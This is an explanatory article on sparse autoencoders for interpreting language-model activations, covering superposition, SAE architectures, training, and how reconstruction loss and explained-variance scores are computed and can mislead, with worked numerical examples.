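# Reconstruction loss in sparse autoencoders: what it measures and how training and held-out values compare

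## What a sparse autoencoder is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on lists of numbers computed inside a larger network, usually a language model. The SAE turns each list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then uses the longer list to approximate the original. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original and the approximation. The reconstruction loss is the average of this error over a dataset, and it is usually the first number people check when judging an SAE.

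Researchers build SAEs to get the long list in the middle. They hope that each of its few nonzero entries, unlike the original numbers, stands for something a person can name, such as Korean text or a legal citation. SAEs are a method in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks work by breaking their computations into parts.

### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. (A vision model computes one for each image patch.) The vector's length is fixed for each model. It is 2,048 for Qwen3-1.7B and 4,096 for Qwen3-8B, two of the open language models for which the Qwen Team released SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Researchers can read activations at several points within a layer, most commonly from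 the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

One way to interpret an activation is to look at each coordinate separately. In many layers each coordinate is the output of a single neuron, so one can collect the inputs that make that neuron fire strongly and look for what they share. This works for some neurons, such as those in image models that reliably detect curves, but it often fails because the inputs share nothing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples: a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that fires for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

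### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a model represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. Researchers call these properties features, though nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of the word. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and leaned towards defining a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

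On their account, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *d*. Superposition is the use of those extra directions. It causes interference, because a feature that is present also looks like a faint trace of every other feature whose direction is not quite perpendicular to its own. If most features are absent most of the time, such collisions are rare and do little harm. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as having far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

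Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a tiny network trained to compress five artificial features, of unequal importance, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and discarded the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

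That shows superposition can happen, but the same authors say it is very unclear how far the result applies to real networks. A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition either. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network's average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

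If the hypothesis is right, the task is to work out which few directions were added together to make a given activation, from a list with many more directions than the activation has dimensions. This problem has more unknowns than equations, so it generally has no unique answer, but it becomes solvable when nearly all the unknowns are known to be zero. Mathematicians have long studied it under the names of compressed sensing and dictionary learning, and have much stronger algorithms for it than an SAE. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it scales to very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features the model itself can't access.

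### The encoder, the decoder and one forward pass

An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, the basic version is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The activation *x* has *d* numbers, and *z* holds the values of the *n* hidden units, where *n* is normally much larger than *d*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden units are called latents. Each latent's row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it is active, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The full set of columns is called the dictionary.

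A latent is a direction that the SAE has learned, while a feature is something the model is hypothesised to represent. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, separated the terms this way. Bricken and colleagues, like most early authors, used "feature" for both. Calling a latent a feature assumes that it matches something the model represents, which is an empirical question.

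A case small enough to do by hand has activations of two numbers and a dictionary of three latents. Let the three directions be

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.6,\ 0.8), \quad d_3 = (-0.6,\ -0.8),$$

each of length 1. Let the rows of the encoder be the same three vectors, let $b_{\text{pre}}$ be (1, 1), and let $b_{\text{enc}}$ be −0.2 for every latent. The activation to encode is *x* = (0, 3).

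1. Subtract $b_{\text{pre}}$, which leaves (−1, 2).
2. Take the dot product with each encoder row. The results are −1, 2.2 and −1.
3. Add $b_{\text{enc}}$ to get −1.2, 2.0 and −1.2.
4. Apply ReLU. Only the second latent survives, so *z* = (0, 2, 0).
5. Decode: 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6), and adding $b_{\text{pre}}$ back gives $\hat{x}$ = (−0.2, 2.6).
6. The squared error is (0 + 0.2)² + (3 − 2.6)² = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

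The first coordinate of the activation in this example is also a polysemantic neuron. All three directions change it, so its value alone is not enough to identify which latent was responsible.

In trained SAEs, unlike this one, the encoder rows differ from the decoder columns. Bricken and colleagues found that when several latents have similar directions, their encoder rows point further apart, which helps stop one latent from firing on another's inputs.

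### The training loss

Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small, averaged over many activations. For the basic SAE the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared error just computed. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values (which are never negative) times a constant λ that the researcher picks. Without this penalty, an SAE with 2*d* latents could copy every activation exactly and reveal nothing, by using one latent for each coordinate's positive part and another for its negative part.

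Researchers want to keep the number of active latents low, but that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. The L1 penalty is a workable substitute with two known defects, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes. The first is that halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers usually prevent this by holding the decoder directions at length 1. The second is shrinkage, in which training pushes the latents' values below what the best reconstruction needs, because the penalty depends on how large those values are as well as on whether the latents are active.

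In the worked example, the L1 penalty accounts for 0.04 of the squared error of 0.20. If only the second latent is active, with value *z*, the squared error is 0.16 + (2.2 − *z*)², which is lowest at *z* = 2.2. Adding an L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 moves the minimum to *z* = 2.0, the value that the encoder above produced. The total loss is 1.00 there, compared with 1.04 at *z* = 2.2. The other 0.16 of the squared error arises because no direction in the dictionary exactly matches the input's.

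### TopK and its relatives

Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty altogether. Their TopK SAE computes the same dot products, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

The researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it, and nothing shrinks the values that are kept. With *k* = 1, the example gives *z* = (0, 2.2, 0), a reconstruction of (−0.32, 2.76) and an error of 0.16. The drawback is that every token gets exactly *k* latents, regardless of how much there is to describe.

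Two variants relax this limit. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies it to a whole batch of activations, so that some use a single latent and others more than 80, and replaces the batch rule with one fixed threshold after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty depends on the number of active latents rather than the size of their values.

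All of these are in current use. *Qwen-Scope* consists of TopK SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses JumpReLU with a penalty that steers each SAE towards a chosen number of active latents.

### Width, L0 and dead latents

The width of an SAE, *n*, is the number of latents in it. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million on GPT-4. Most of the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs are 16 times as wide as the activations they encode, and the widest are 64 times.

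L0 is the number of latents active on an input. For a TopK SAE it equals *k*, while for the other designs it varies from token to token, so people quote the average. The SAEs that McDougall and colleagues released have target L0 values between 10 and 150. *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google's usage notes for one set of these SAEs, generally recommends a width of 64k or 256k and an L0 of 30 to 60. A *Qwen-Scope* SAE for Qwen3-8B with *k* = 50 describes an activation of 4,096 numbers using 50 of its 65,536 latents, less than 0.1 per cent of its dictionary.

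Some latents never fire. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active on any of 10 million tokens. Dead latents tend to stay dead, because a latent whose value is always zero doesn't affect the reconstruction and so receives no gradient from the squared error. They can make an SAE's stated width badly misleading. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE trained by Templeton and colleagues in 2024 in which only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. In Gao and colleagues' own experiments, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures.

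Bricken and colleagues periodically found dead latents and reset them to respond to inputs that the SAE reconstructed poorly. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a small auxiliary loss that trained dead latents to predict the error left by the live ones. With both measures, 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

### The training data

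Researchers train an SAE on a language model's activations, not on text. They run the finished model over a large corpus and record the activation vector at one chosen point for each token. The model's own weights don't change while the SAE trains. Each SAE is normally trained on one point in one layer, so covering a whole model takes dozens or hundreds of them. *Gemma Scope* contains more than 400, not counting versions that differ only in sparsity.

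Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer model on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public text collection, and took the activations of 250 tokens from each, 10 billion vectors in total. They trained on just over 8 billion of these, using none twice, and shuffled them so that each batch mixed many passages. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on between 4 and 16 billion tokens, using the most for the widest SAEs, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their largest SAE.

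The training text varies between studies. Lieberum and colleagues drew theirs from the same distribution as the pretraining data of the first Gemma models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, even though the models they studied were tuned to follow instructions. McDougall and colleagues, also for instruction-tuned models, finished the training on chat data instead.

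Researchers also exclude some activations. Lieberum and colleagues drop those from padding and from the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The Qwen Team discards activations of extreme length, which in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B occur mostly at the first token of a sequence. Because the error is squared, a few of these could affect the average more than thousands of ordinary activations.

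## Why reconstruction error became the standard measure

The direct way to judge an SAE would be to compare its latents with a list of the features that the model represents. No such list exists for any language model, so researchers measure how much of each activation the SAE gives back. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Nobody knows the model's true features, so nobody can mark the latents right or wrong one by one.
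2. An explanation built from latents covers only what the latents rebuild. The activation *x* equals the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ plus a remainder *e*, and statements about the latents don't apply to *e*.
3. The size of *e* therefore limits how much the explanation leaves out.

The last step has an exact version. Later parts of a model mostly begin by taking weighted sums of the activation's coordinates. If the weights are *w*, using the reconstruction in place of the activation changes the sum by *w·e*, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

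$$(w \cdot x - w \cdot \hat{x})^2 = (w \cdot e)^2 \le \|w\|^2\,\|e\|^2.$$

If the weights have length 1, the squared change in the weighted sum can't exceed the reconstruction error. The worked example in the previous section had an error of 0.20, so no such sum can be off by more than √0.20, or about 0.45. Averaged over a dataset, the squared change can't exceed the reconstruction loss. These limits apply only to the weighted sum, and the nonlinear steps that follow can amplify a small change or erase it.

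Reconstruction error is also convenient. Computing it takes one pass through the SAE on activations the researcher has already collected, and requires no labels or human judgement. It varies smoothly with the SAE's weights, so gradient descent can minimize it directly, and researchers can use the same number as a score at every training step.

Alternatives to reconstruction error require more resources or more assumptions. To test whether an SAE had found particular properties, such as sentiment or the language of a text, Gao and colleagues had to assemble 61 labelled datasets, and they concede that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. They also tried to check whether written explanations of latents were too broad, but this was extremely expensive with GPT-4, so they used a cheaper, cruder method instead.

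Bricken and colleagues had another reason to prefer squared error. They used the example of a single on-off neuron to show that a network can sometimes lower a prediction loss by merging unrelated features. Under squared error, merged and separate representations can achieve the same loss, so the sparsity penalty can tip training toward the separate ones. Otherwise, they remark, the learned dictionary might itself contain superposition.

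### From photographs to language models

The pairing of squared error with a sparsity term comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. Their hypothesis was that these cells are what one gets from describing natural images with few active parts at a time. They first wrote the cost to be minimized partly in words:

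$$E = -[\text{preserve information}] - \lambda\,[\text{sparseness}]$$

The first term is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, chosen as a stand-in for lost information.

They first ran the method on artificial images made of known parts, and it recovered the parts. They then trained a dictionary of 192 elements on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten landscape photographs. Most of the elements came to resemble small oriented edges, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the variance of the images. But the case for the method depended on how closely the elements resembled measurements from real cells, and a low error couldn't have established that resemblance. Principal components analysis gives the lowest squared error possible for a given number of linear components, yet its components were spread across the whole patch and the vast majority looked nothing like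 the measurements from cells.

Olshausen and Field also noticed that their measure, squared error, gives most weight to low frequencies in natural scenes (the broad areas of light and dark) because most of the variance is there. They filtered the photographs beforehand to counteract this.

Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, applied the method to superposition in their 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They picked random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and added a few together at a time to make artificial activations. They then trained an SAE with an L1 penalty to reconstruct these activations, and scored it by finding the most similar latent for each true direction and averaging the similarities.

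With a suitable penalty, the SAE recovered the true directions almost completely. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought an SAE might reconstruct well with the wrong directions. That did happen when the penalty was too weak, and they warned that reconstruction loss alone can't show whether an SAE has recovered the true features.

A real language model offers no true directions to compare with, so Conjecture proposed three other signs that an SAE has the right width and penalty:

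- Dead latents begin to appear, which in the artificial data happened almost only when the dictionary was wider than the number of true features.
- The reconstruction loss stays nearly flat over a range of penalties, then jumps.
- SAEs of different widths learn similar directions, on the theory that there are many ways to be wrong and one way to be right.

On the artificial data, these signs roughly indicated which settings worked. On a small six-layer language model, they were inconclusive. No latents died even in the largest dictionaries, the loss had no obvious peak to guide the choice of settings, and SAEs of different widths often learned quite different directions. One of the report's authors later wrote that he strongly suspected these SAEs were undertrained.

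### The search for something better

Bricken and colleagues had the same problem a year later. They write that in most of machine learning, researchers can judge whether a method works by an easily measured number such as the test loss, which is a model's loss on examples it did not train on. They spent "quite some time" looking for a similar number for SAEs but found none satisfactory.

Their first candidate came from information theory and treated the best dictionary as the one that minimizes the total information in the autoencoder and the data together. The result did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparse they were, although the measure seemed like a natural way to trade error against sparsity. An SAE with hundreds of latents active per token and a low error could score better than a sparser one with a higher error.

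"Towards Monosemanticity" relied on four guides to judge its sparse autoencoders. The researchers read latents by hand to see whether they made sense, and looked at how many were alive and how often each one fired. They checked the reconstruction loss, which they thought should be low because the ultimate goal was to explain what the MLP layer does. They also tested the method on toy models whose true features they knew.

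Most of these guides are hard to turn into a score. Some latents looked meaningless to Bricken and colleagues until they studied them more closely. The team found firing rates extremely useful but didn't understand them well enough to get a clear signal of progress. Toy models are informative about the method, but not about a particular SAE for a particular language model. Only reconstruction loss applied to the real model, gave a single number, and was clearly better when lower. This probably explains why it later became dominant better than any argument that it measures the right thing.

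Researchers who use reconstruction error acknowledge its limits. Gao and colleagues, who fitted detailed scaling laws to it, write that improving reconstruction and sparsity "is not the ultimate objective" of an SAE. They note that people train an SAE for its latents, whereas they typically care only about a language model's predictions, which its loss measures. They therefore also tested how well the language model performs when it runs on the reconstruction, whether known properties have a corresponding latent, whether simple explanations fit the latents, and whether switching off one latent changes only a few of the model's outputs.

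Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) report in *SAEBench*, a suite of evaluations for SAEs, that most work on improving SAEs measures only whether reconstruction improves at a given sparsity. They consider the curve of reconstruction against sparsity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE. Researchers still report reconstruction, though often alongside other tests. For example, *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a design for features that form hierarchies, reports explained variance and downstream loss at four levels of sparsity, along with scores for interpretability and hierarchy.

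Reconstruction error at a given sparsity is the main measure used in practice, though its users acknowledge that it is a proxy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines the quality of an SAE as how well its latent directions align with semantically meaningful features, and describes the newer metrics in *SAEBench* as proxies for that too.

### Where the argument holds and where it fails

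High reconstruction error means that an explanation based on the SAE's latents is an incomplete description of the activation, even if every latent is interpretable, because the latents and their values don't account for everything in it. The SAE may lack a latent for some feature, or it may have the right latents but give them values that are too small, as happens with shrinkage. It is also possible that the model doesn't use the part that is left out.

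A low error is harder to interpret, even as a measure of completeness, because it is a total over all directions. Suppose an activation is (100, 1) and the SAE returns (100, 0). The squared error is 1 and the activation's squared length is 10,001, so the error is only about 0.01% of the total, even though the SAE missed the second coordinate entirely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in real models, an SAE that accurately rebuilds one dominant direction can have a low overall error while rebuilding the rest of the activation badly.

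Even an error of zero would not show that the latents match the model's features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a short proof for a linear autoencoder with no sparsity term. Let the columns of *W* be perpendicular directions of length 1. The latent values are $z = W^\top x$ and the reconstruction is $WW^\top x$. Now rotate the dictionary by any orthogonal matrix *Q*, so that $W' = WQ$. Then

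$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top,$$

and the two dictionaries give identical reconstructions for every input, although their latents are different.

Suppose, for example, that a model represents Korean text along (1, 0) and legal citations along (0, 1), and the dictionary contains exactly these directions. A Korean token with activation (2, 0) gets the latent values 2 and 0. Rotating the dictionary by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), changes the token's latent values to 1.41 and −1.41. The directions scaled by these values still add up to (2, 0), so the error is zero in both cases, but after the rotation the latents are polysemantic, with each responding to both Korean and legal citations.

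A sparsity penalty would favour the original dictionary, because the rotated one uses two latents for a token that the original describes with one. The proof does not apply once that penalty is added, and the paper doesn't claim that real SAEs rotate their features in this way.

Sparsity can also favour the wrong dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues describe a failure known as feature absorption, which occurs when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose that the model represents the two along perpendicular directions *m* and *p*, each of length 1. The activation for a non-pig mammal is *m*, and for a pig it is *m* + *p*. Two dictionaries reconstruct both without error:

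| Dictionary | Latents active on a pig | L1 penalty on a pig, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| *m* and *p* | 2 | 2 |
| *m* and (*m* + *p*)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 |

For other mammals, the two dictionaries have equal loss, with one latent active at a value of 1. The total loss therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "mammal" latent does not activate on pigs. Anyone labelling that latent from the examples that activate it would probably call it a mammal detector and miss the gap. Training to a lower loss would not fix the gap, because the loss causes it.

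Some SAEs have low reconstruction error but poor latents, though how often this happens in real SAEs is an empirical question. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one SAE explained about 67% of the variance in synthetic data but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features. In the comparison in *Tree SAE*, MP-SAE had the best reconstruction but the least interpretable latents, and its interpretability score fell as more latents became active.

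The training loss also does not measure how the model uses its activations. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE's latents could in theory reflect structure in the text alone and be irrelevant to how the network functions. The reconstruction loss cannot rule this out, so they tested individual latents by removing a latent's contribution and observing how the model's predictions changed. For example, removing a latent that fires on Arabic script made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters.

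### The same reasoning with words in place of latents

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same argument to explanations written in English. It describes a system made from two copies of a language model. The first receives an activation and writes a few short passages about it, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Anthropic argues that nobody can check the text directly, because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so an explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

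In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) measure the loss as the squared error between the original activation and the reconstructed one. They first train both copies of the model on another model's summaries of text, which typically brings the explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning that penalizes the squared error then raises the explained variance to between 0.6 and 0.8.

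The results partly support reconstruction as a proxy. As explained variance rose, the explanations also improved on five tests with known answers, although some gains were modest. On a classification test with Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, the score increased from 83% to 86%.

The proxy also failed in ways one would expect from the argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the explained variance increased. With the summaries, the text stayed readable but contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but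 the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

Anthropic calls the risk of wrong explanations the method's most important limitation. False claims about the model's internal reasoning are much harder to catch than false claims about the input, which are easy to catch by rereading it. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the explanations and try to corroborate their findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

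## How to turn squared error into a number that can be read

A reconstruction loss of 0.25 could belong to an excellent SAE or a useless one, depending on how large the activations are and how the researcher added up the errors. Suppose four tokens have the activations

$$(11,\ 0), \quad (9,\ 0), \quad (10,\ 1), \quad (10,\ -1).$$

Their mean is (10, 0), and each point is a distance of 1 from it. An SAE recovers half of each deviation from the mean, so it returns (10.5, 0), (9.5, 0), (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5). Each squared error is 0.25, the total is 1, and the reconstruction loss is 0.25.

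If the activations and the reconstructions were all ten times as large, the loss would be 25, although the SAE would still recover exactly half of each deviation. Activation sizes differ by much more than this between real models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on four small language models from different families and found that median activation length differed between them by a factor of about a thousand. Because the error is squared, two SAEs with the same proportional error could have losses that differ by a factor of about a million. The same problem arises between layers of one model, because activations often grow longer as more layers add to the residual stream.

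The loss also depends on the definition of "mean squared error". *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the usual definition for vectors, which sums the squared errors over an activation's coordinates and then averages over tokens. Some code also averages over the coordinates, which turns 0.25 into 0.125 in the example and divides the loss by 4,096 for Qwen3-8B.

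### Dividing by a baseline

The usual remedy is to divide the error by the error of something trivial. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) uses the mean activation $\bar{x}$ as a guess for every token:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}.$$

Gao and colleagues call the same ratio normalised MSE. In the example, guessing the mean gives a total error of 4, so the FVU is 1/4 and the explained variance is 75%. Multiplying every activation and reconstruction by ten makes the ratio 100/400, which is still 1/4. Averaging the errors over coordinates instead of summing them doesn't change the ratio either.

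An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean. The FVU has no upper limit. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out that it exceeds 1 whenever the SAE's total error is greater than the variance, which makes the explained variance negative.

Two other scores compare each reconstruction with its own activation and then average over the *N* tokens. They are the per-token normalised error and the cosine similarity:

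$$\mathrm{NMSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\|x_t\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{cosine} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{x_t \cdot \hat{x}_t}{\|x_t\|\,\|\hat{x}_t\|}.$$

The table gives all these scores for the four tokens, along with an uncentred version of explained variance that divides by $\sum_t \|x_t\|^2$ instead. The last column gives the scores for a "reconstruction" that uses no latents and always returns (10, 0).

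| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 | The SAE | The mean alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVU | perfect | no better than the mean | 0.25 | 1 |
| Explained variance | no better than the mean | perfect | 0.75 | 0 |
| Uncentred explained variance | no better than returning zeros | perfect | 0.9975 | 0.990 |
| Per-token normalised error | perfect | no better than returning zeros | 0.0025 | 0.010 |
| Cosine similarity | perpendicular to the activation | same direction as the activation | 0.9994 | 0.9975 |

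The same SAE has an explained variance of 75% and a cosine similarity of 0.9994, which sounds far better. But all four activations point in nearly the same direction, so the mean alone already has a cosine similarity of 0.9975. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it can miss shrinkage entirely. An SAE that returned every activation at half its true length would score 1.

The FVU is a pooled score. It adds up all the errors before dividing once, so tokens with long activations can count for far more than others. The per-token error divides each token's error first, which gives every token equal weight. Ognev and colleagues train with the per-token error and evaluate with the pooled, centred score. The explained variance of their ordinary single-model SAEs ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, a narrow range given how much the activations differed in length.

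A few tokens can distort a per-token average, because the ratio can be enormous when an activation is very short or the SAE rebuilds it unusually badly. *The Geometric Wall* (2026), which relates SAE error to the geometry of activations across 68 layers of two language models, found the plain mean unstable for this reason, so it used a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values. Switching to the median, the geometric mean or a cosine distance barely changed its results.

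### Which mean to subtract, if any

Two 2026 papers show how differently people can compute a score with much the same name. Ognev and colleagues subtract the mean activation in the denominator, as in the FVU formula. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, don't:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t\|^2}.$$

They call this explained variance "as is customary", but add that it is really the fraction of the activations' squared length that the SAE recovers.

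In the example, the squared lengths are 121, 81, 101 and 101, which add up to 404. An SAE that misses half of every deviation from the mean gets an uncentred score of 1 − 1/404, or 99.75%. Guessing the mean every time gets 1 − 4/404, or 99.0%, so all the latents together add only about three-quarters of a percentage point.

An uncentred score is still usable if the researcher also reports what the mean alone would get on the same tokens. Dividing one shortfall by the other recovers the FVU:

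$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{1 - 0.9975}{1 - 0.9901} \approx 0.25.$$

Centring matters more the further the mean is from zero, relative to the spread around it. If the mean were zero, the two formulas would agree. Cagnetta and Acevedo report values above 0.7 at every layer of the five models they studied, and above 0.8 at most layers. These values can't be ranked against the 0.81 to 0.87 that Ognev and colleagues report without the mean-only score for each layer.

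A third formula is also in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* both compute

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i)},$$

where *i* runs over the coordinates and each variance is over tokens. This centres the errors as well as the activations, so a constant mistake disappears from the score. Suppose the SAE in the example added (1, 0) to every reconstruction. Its total squared error would rise from 1 to 5, and the explained variance would fall from 75% to −25%. The third formula would still give 75%. In practice the two should nearly agree on data like the training data, because training can adjust the SAE's biases to remove a constant offset. On other data the offset might come back, and the third formula wouldn't register it.

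Even researchers who centre activations can mean different things by "the mean". Gao and colleagues first subtract the average of each activation's coordinates from that activation and scale the result to length 1. They then compare the reconstruction error with the error from always predicting the mean over tokens. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators, whose activations change over a series of generation steps, and subtracts a separate mean for each step and coordinate. Using one mean for all steps would leave the differences between steps in the denominator, so any reconstruction would get a higher score for the same error.

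One test in the same paper has a baseline that is harder to beat than the mean, a linear model of how activations change between steps. This model explained 0.666 of the variance in the first five steps without using any sparse code. Adding the SAE's reconstruction of what the linear model missed raised this to 0.762. The SAE therefore removed a bit less than 30% of the error the linear model left, which is harder to see from 0.762 alone.

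The formula can also be wrong. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists both "explained variance" and a legacy version among its metrics, and describes the legacy version as a previously used, incorrect formula. Scores from before and after such a correction can appear under the same name.

### Massive activations

Centring fixes the problem with the four tokens, but a single unusual token can bring it back. Add a fifth token with the activation (1000, 0), and suppose that the SAE returns (980, 0). The squared error on this token is 400, so it holds 400 of the 401 units of error. It also moves the mean to (208, 0) and raises the total variance from 4 to 784,084. The centred explained variance is now

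$$1 - \frac{401}{784{,}084} \approx 99.95\%,$$

even though the SAE rebuilds the other four tokens no better than before. Meanwhile the raw reconstruction loss has gone up from 0.25 to 80.2.

If the SAE instead returned (10, 0) for the same token, the explained variance would be about −25%. One token can therefore move the score across this whole range while the reconstructions of the other four stay the same.

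Language models do produce activations like this, which researchers call massive activations. Cagnetta and Acevedo describe a few tokens whose activations are ten to a hundred times as long as any other token's. The first token of each text is one, and from the middle of Qwen3-8B onwards there is sometimes a second, often a digit. At layers 6 to 15 of that model, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the SAEs' reconstruction error. Those SAEs came from *Qwen-Scope*, which excluded extremely long activations from training, and that is probably why the SAEs reconstruct such activations so badly.

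SAEs that do train on massive activations can have the reverse problem, in which one well-rebuilt direction hides errors elsewhere. In the middle layers of the models that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component, the single direction in which the activations vary most. Let $w_1$ be that direction's share of the variance. The overall FVU is then a weighted average of the FVU along this direction and the FVU of everything else, which the paper calls content:

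$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

When the first term is negligible, the overall FVU understates the content error by a factor of $1/(1 - w_1)$. This factor was about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. The same effect appears in the five-token example, where the second coordinate has a variance of 2 and an error of 0.5, so 25% of its variance is unexplained, compared with 0.05% overall.

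The effect also appears in vision models. For DINOv2-base, the same paper found an FVU of 0.013 overall and 0.343 for content. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), a separate study of image models, also reports scores for outlier tokens with unusually long activations. For its DINOv2-B SAE, the FVU was 0.039 over all tokens and 0.001 over the outliers, and the cosine similarities were 0.911 and 0.999. A reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.911 misses at least 17% of the activation's squared length (1 − 0.911²), so the overall FVU of 0.039 overstates how well the SAE reconstructs ordinary tokens.

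The problem is smaller in some SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also compared content FVU with total FVU for publicly released SAEs. The median ratio was 1.02 to 1.05 for *Gemma Scope*, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but 2.1 for *Gemma Scope 2* and 98.8 for *Qwen-Scope* when the evaluation included all tokens.

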